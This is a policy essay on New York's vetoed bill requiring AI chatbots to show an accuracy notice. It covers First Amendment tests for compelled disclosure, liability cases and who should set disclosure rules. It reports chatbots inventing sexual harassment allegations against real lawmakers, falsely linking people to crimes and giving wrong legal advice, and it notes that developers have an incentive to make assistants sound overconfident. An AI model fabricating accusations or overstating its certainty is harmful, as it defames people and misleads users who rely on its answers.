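In April 2024, a tipster sent City & State, a New York political magazine, a screenshot of Meta's chatbot describing a sexual harassment scandal that had never happened. Reporters then gave the chatbot the names of more than a dozen state lawmakers, each with the words "sexual harassment", and it made up allegations, investigations and punishments for most of them (*Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment*, City & State, 2024). One answer involved a state senator who does not exist. The real lawmakers named in false answers included Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Clyde Vanel, who led the legislature's two panels on internet technology.

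When reporters asked directly whether a lawmaker had faced such accusations, the chatbot often replied correctly that it had found nothing, and gave links to sources. The invented stories never had links. Meta's spokesperson pointed out that the product already told people its output might be "inaccurate or inappropriate". That warning applied to every answer, so the missing links were a better clue that a scandal was made up.

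Gonzalez and Vanel nevertheless proposed a law requiring such a notice. An earlier version lapsed with the 2023–2024 session, and Vanel introduced Assembly Bill A3411 in January 2025. The table compares the original text in New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025) with the final wording of the matching Senate bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). The table's description of the original penalty comes from a law firm's summary, Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026).

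| | Original bill | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Term used | Warning | Notice |
| Message | Outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate" | Outputs "may be inaccurate" |
| Display | Conspicuous, and likely to "consistently apprise the user" | Clear and conspicuous |
| Systems covered | Any whose main function is to generate content | Self-supervised models that generate text, images, audio or other content |
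| Maximum penalty | $25,000 | $1,000 per violation |

The final bill's only requirement was to display the notice on the system's user interface. Each user who didn't get the notice counted as a separate violation, so a company that failed to show it to a million New Yorkers could have faced penalties of up to $1 billion. The bill didn't define "clearly and conspicuously" or name an agency to enforce the rule. It also didn't require companies to disclose a system's error rate or indicate which answers to doubt.

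The Assembly passed the bill on January 28, 2026, and the Senate passed it on March 9, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411* (2025). PRIA's *New York A 3411* records the March 9 vote as 58 to 2. A lawyer quoted in Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement* expected the bill to be the country's first law of its kind.

#### The industry's objections

Technology companies opposed the bill through their trade associations. NetChoice had called an earlier version vague and broad enough to cover a huge range of businesses. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked for a veto in August 2026. Its letter (CCIA, 2026) largely repeated the one it had sent to the Assembly the previous year (CCIA, 2025). Some of its objections were out of date because it still quoted "consistently apprise" and "inappropriate", phrases lawmakers had since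 deleted. Others still applied, such as the questions of how a voice assistant could "display" anything and whether an "instance" meant a session or a single prompt.

The American Fintech Council (2026), which represents financial technology companies and banks, made the most substantial criticism. It objected that the notice would not help users judge when to be careful or which limitations matter. It also argued that people who saw the notice constantly would stop reading it, and that those who took it seriously might distrust correct account balances and payment details. The council wanted any future law to cover general-purpose systems, set workable rules for voice interfaces, and exempt internal tools and ordinary customer service.

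The first part of this criticism is right, but it also supports more informative disclosure. The proposed exemption for customer service is less convincing, because a bank's chatbot can be wrong about a fee just as a general assistant can. A bank could show that its tool deserves lighter treatment by publishing its error rate.

#### The veto

Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20, 2026. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but considered this bill inflexible. It would have applied to artistic and expressive content not meant to be factual, and she thought it "may present constitutional and pragmatic challenges". Netflix, the Motion Picture Association, and trade groups whose members include OpenAI and Meta had lobbied her on the bill.

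Her point about art is fair, since a warning that "this may be inaccurate" means little beside a picture of a dragon. But lawmakers could fix that with an exemption, and New York governors often sign a bill in return for a promise to amend it the following year. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) counts at least five such deals among the 40 bills that Hochul signed from the same batch.

Vanel said he had worked with the industry to make the wording flexible, and hoped to reach a compromise with the governor in 2027. Some platforms, including ChatGPT, already show a notice on screen, while Grok's is in its terms of service. Hochul still supports other AI regulation. *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026) reports that days after the veto she signed a five-year moratorium on selling toys with AI chatbots and promised that AI would feature in her next annual address.

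### When can a state compel a company to disclose facts?

A law that makes a company publish information about its product regulates the company's speech, so the First Amendment applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that US courts use. Strict scrutiny is the default when the government dictates what someone must say, and laws rarely survive it. Intermediate scrutiny, or the *Central Hudson* test, applies to commercial speech and requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary.

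The most lenient test is *Zauderer*, named after an Ohio lawyer whose case reached the Supreme Court in 1985. He advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe other costs. The Court let Ohio require him to say so. Under *Zauderer*, a state can compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome.

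In 2018, the Supreme Court gave more weight to the word "uncontroversial" when it struck down a California law requiring notices in crisis pregnancy centers, partly because the notices concerned abortion. Lower courts have since disagreed about how far this reasoning extends.

| Required disclosure | Result | Test applied |
|---|---|---|
| Calorie counts on menus in New York City | Upheld on appeal | *Zauderer* |
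| Warning about cell phone radiation | Upheld on appeal, 2019 | *Zauderer* |
| Graphic warnings on cigarettes | Upheld on appeal, 2024 | *Zauderer* |
| Notice that an algorithm set a price using personal data | Upheld by a trial court, 2025; appealed | *Zauderer* |
| Summary of an AI model's training data | Left in force by a trial court, 2026; appealed | Intermediate |
| Warning that the weedkiller glyphosate is "known" to cause cancer | Blocked on appeal | Intermediate |
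| Texas warning about food ingredients | Blocked for now by a trial court, 2026; appealed | Strict and intermediate |
| Reports on social media companies' handling of hate speech and misinformation | Blocked on appeal, 2024 | Strict |

The pricing case is the closest precedent for New York's AI notice. Retailers argued that the phrase "set by an algorithm using your personal data" would make customers think something sinister was going on. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected this as speculation. He found the statement factual because the law applied only when it was true, as the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) show. He also found that a company's dislike of a disclosure did not make it controversial.

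Rakoff distinguished the glyphosate warning, which an appeals court had found misleading. *NAWG v. Bonta* explains that California required the warning because the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified the chemical as a probable cause of cancer. The warning's word "known" had a special legal meaning that shoppers would not guess, so a literally true statement could mislead them.

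The Texas law's warning is presented as the view of regulators in four foreign jurisdictions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which opposes the law. According to DLA Piper (2026), the trial court held that *Zauderer* did not apply and that the law would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny.

The most direct test of a disclosure law for AI developers is a case over a California law that requires them to post a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI asked the court to suspend the law. Judge Jesus Bernal refused, reasoning that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test, and warned that xAI might still win the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces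 parts of the decision.

#### What advocates want the courts to decide

Businesses and their allies want to confine *Zauderer* to its original purpose. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues that the Supreme Court meant the ruling to prevent deception, not to let governments compel any statement connected with a sale. On this view, a state could require an accuracy figure only to correct a misleading claim, so a company that said nothing about accuracy might not have to give one.

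This remains a minority position among judges. In the cigarette case, the Fifth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, found the warnings factual and uncontroversial. It also held that *Zauderer* covers compelled commercial speech in general (Tushnet, 2024, *5th Circuit allows image-based tobacco warnings in barest nod to consistency*). The privacy group EPIC (2026) is urging the appeals court in the pricing case to uphold the notice. In the California appeal, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), the court was asked in a July brief to apply the *Zauderer* test.

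CCIA overstates the case law when it claims that courts have allowed compulsory warnings only where the science is "absolute and incontrovertible". The court that upheld the cell phone notice acknowledged disagreement about the dangers of radiation. Calorie counts and pricing notices don't depend on settling a scientific dispute.

#### How each kind of AI disclosure might fare

US courts do not seem to have ruled on a requirement to disclose an assistant's accuracy, so we can only predict how they would rule from cases about other products. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts about the product instead of judgments, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

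A blanket notice fits this advice well. "Outputs may be inaccurate" is true of every chatbot, and companies that already display it can hardly call it controversial. A3411's main legal weakness was its scope, since a court might ask why a tool for making animations needed the notice.

Performance records are also factual, but some measures could mislead readers. Most people would probably take Claude Fable 5.1's "hallucination rate" of 69% to mean that most of its answers are wrong, but it got only about 22% of the test questions wrong. If a state required that phrase, a developer could make the same argument that succeeded against the word "known" in "known to cause cancer". A plain statement such as "22 of 100 test questions answered incorrectly", with the test named, would be easier to defend. It would also let people compare models more directly than a summary of training data does.

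A rule requiring a confidence level on every answer is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it would force developers to put an estimate, such as "This answer is 70% likely to be right", into the answer itself. In September 2026, a federal judge in New York held that rent recommendations were commercial speech even though software generated them, and suspended part of a law restricting their use. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, notes that the ruling is preliminary and that the judge called it a "close call". An assistant's answer about history or religion is much further from a commercial transaction than a suggested rent, so a developer could argue for strict scrutiny. Requiring a number on disputed political claims would also make companies take positions on them. A state would have a better chance of defending its law if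 it let developers choose how their assistants express confidence, then required them to publish how often the answers given with each expression were right.

Outside checks could raise a separate problem if they exposed users' conversations. In August 2026, a federal appeals court struck down a New York City law that made delivery apps give restaurants their customers' names and contact details. The judges objected to making the apps disclose information about customers, not just about their own services, and suggested asking customers to opt in, according to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026). The problem would be smaller if auditors worked inside a developer's systems and published only totals.

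### Why make disclosure compulsory?

Users are poor judges of an assistant's reliability, and a model's internal probabilities are often a better guide than its prose. Developers therefore have, or could get, information that users need and can't produce themselves. Drug regulators require labels for the same reason. But most people already know that AI makes mistakes, so this argument supports requiring performance records or answer-level confidence and gives little support to the notice New York proposed.

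Developers also gain from making their assistants sound certain. The hedges that most helped people answer medical questions also made them least willing to use the system, and medical disclaimers, which no rule requires, have almost disappeared. A developer that hedges more than its rivals may lose users, and requiring all developers to disclose uncertainty would reduce that risk.

Competition can sometimes reward caution. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis's factual benchmark without having the most correct answers, because the benchmark penalizes errors. A tester with no legal power can give developers a reason to make their models decline to answer more often. The effect probably depends on how many customers look at such rankings, and someone asking a free chatbot about a rash is unlikely to check them.

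The lack of comparable figures is the best argument for compulsory disclosure. Developers rarely publish calibration results, and even one company's figures may not be comparable across its models. Developers could adopt a common method voluntarily, but those with the worst results have the least reason to join. Companies that publish figures, such as Pieces and Workado, also face more risk under deception law than those that publish none.

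### Why leave it voluntary?

Critics can fairly call the measures immature, since testers still struggle to split long answers into claims and grade them reliably. That is a good reason not to require a single accuracy figure for all of an assistant's answers, but a weaker objection to reporting calibration on short factual questions with agreed answers, because most benchmarks already collect nearly all the data needed.

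Rules can also keep a bad format in use. European medicine leaflets still describe side effects as "common" or "rare", although trials have shown that patients misread the words. The risk of this is greatest when a legislature writes the format into a statute, as New York tried to do, because changing it takes another vote. An agency could test several formats on users before choosing one, and replace it if a better one became available.

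Chatbot users probably develop warning fatigue, though nobody has measured it directly. That is mainly a reason to avoid notices that appear with every answer. The concern hardly applies to a page of test results that people consult when choosing an assistant, or to hedges that appear only on doubtful answers.

Companies may also use a required notice as a defense against lawsuits. New York City's chatbot for business owners carried a warning that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased" information, according to Fortune (2024). The chatbot also wrongly told owners that they could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. If such a notice moved the legal risk to the user, a disclosure law could leave people worse off. A3411 didn't address whether displaying the notice would protect a company from a lawsuit. A future bill could state that it does not.

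### Could liability do the job instead?

A state could make companies pay for harmful errors and false claims about accuracy instead of requiring disclosure. It would not have to choose a measure of uncertainty or a format for disclosing it. Each developer could decide whether to prevent harm with better answers, clearer hedges or more refusals, and would have a reason to focus on the errors that do the most damage.

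The few early cases had different outcomes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline's website gave the correct rule on another page, but the tribunal did not expect him to check one part of the site against another. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host, Mark Walters, to embezzlement. Among other reasons, the judge noted that ChatGPT warned users about errors and that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The same year, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over claims by its chatbot that he had taken part in the Capitol riot, as Fortune (2025) reported. They settled, so the case produced no ruling on the legal effect of such warnings.

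These cases suggest that the worry about notices protecting developers from liability is realistic, at least for general assistants. If a blanket notice helps a developer win in court, the threat of liability will encourage developers to display one but give them little reason to offer anything more informative.

Most errors also never lead to a lawsuit. Suppose an assistant gives 50,000 people the wrong date for a tax payment, and each pays a $40 late fee. The total loss is $2 million, but few people would hire a lawyer over $40, and some would never connect the fee with the assistant. A class action could combine their claims, though that may be difficult because the users would have asked different questions and received different answers.

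Liability may even discourage developers from measuring how often their systems are wrong. A developer that finds its assistant is wrong about drug interactions one time in five has created evidence that anyone harmed by such an answer could use in court. If developers had to test their systems and publish the results, they could no longer benefit from not knowing. Mandatory disclosure can therefore complement liability by revealing common errors, while lawsuits compensate people for serious ones.

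### Who should write the rules?

None of the possible rule-setters combines technical knowledge and independence with the ability to act quickly and enforce a rule.

| Rule-setter | Expertise | Independence from developers | Speed | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Low | Fairly high, but open to lobbying | Slow | High |
| Sector regulators | High in their own field | Fairly high | Slow | High in their own field |
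| Standards bodies | High | Mixed | Slow | None without a law or contract |
| Developers acting together | Highest | Lowest | Potentially fast | Weak |
| Independent testers | High | High if their funding is independent | Fast | None |

Legislatures can bind every developer, including those that would rather publish nothing. But in New York, 31 months passed between the false allegations and the veto of a bill requiring a one-sentence notice. Deciding how to count partly correct answers would be much harder for a legislature, and the rule might need revising every year.

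Sector regulators know which errors matter, as when a drug regulator tells a harmless dosing error from a dangerous one. But their rules can change with the government, and HHS has proposed dropping its disclosure requirements for predictive health tools. A general assistant also answers questions about medicine, tax and employment in the same conversation, so several regulators would have to agree on one method or accept different ones.

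Standards bodies are well suited to defining claims, confidence levels and scoring rules. Companies supply many of the engineers on their committees, which brings in expertise but also gives the industry influence over the standards. Standards bodies are also slow, and late standards helped delay the EU's accuracy duties.

Developers know most about their own models and have the conversations that a realistic test should draw on. They can also act quickly, as OpenAI's frequent revisions of its Model Spec show. Under a joint code, they could all start hedging together, so none would have to go first. But any member could gain users by quietly making its assistant sound surer, and the others could do little beyond complaining. Developers would also be choosing the test by which the public judges them.

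Independent testers have already done much of what a standard would require. Artificial Analysis, for example, asks every model the same questions and revised its benchmark within a year of launching it. But testers can't force developers to hand over real conversations, and some may depend on developers for income or early access to models.

Dividing the work would make up for some of these weaknesses. A legislature could create the duty to publish, a standards body could define the measures, testers whom the developers do not choose could produce the figures, and a regulator could enforce the duty. The EU's experience shows that a delay in one part can hold up the whole system. A law could reduce such delays by naming a simple test, such as calibration on short factual questions, for developers to use until the full standard is ready.
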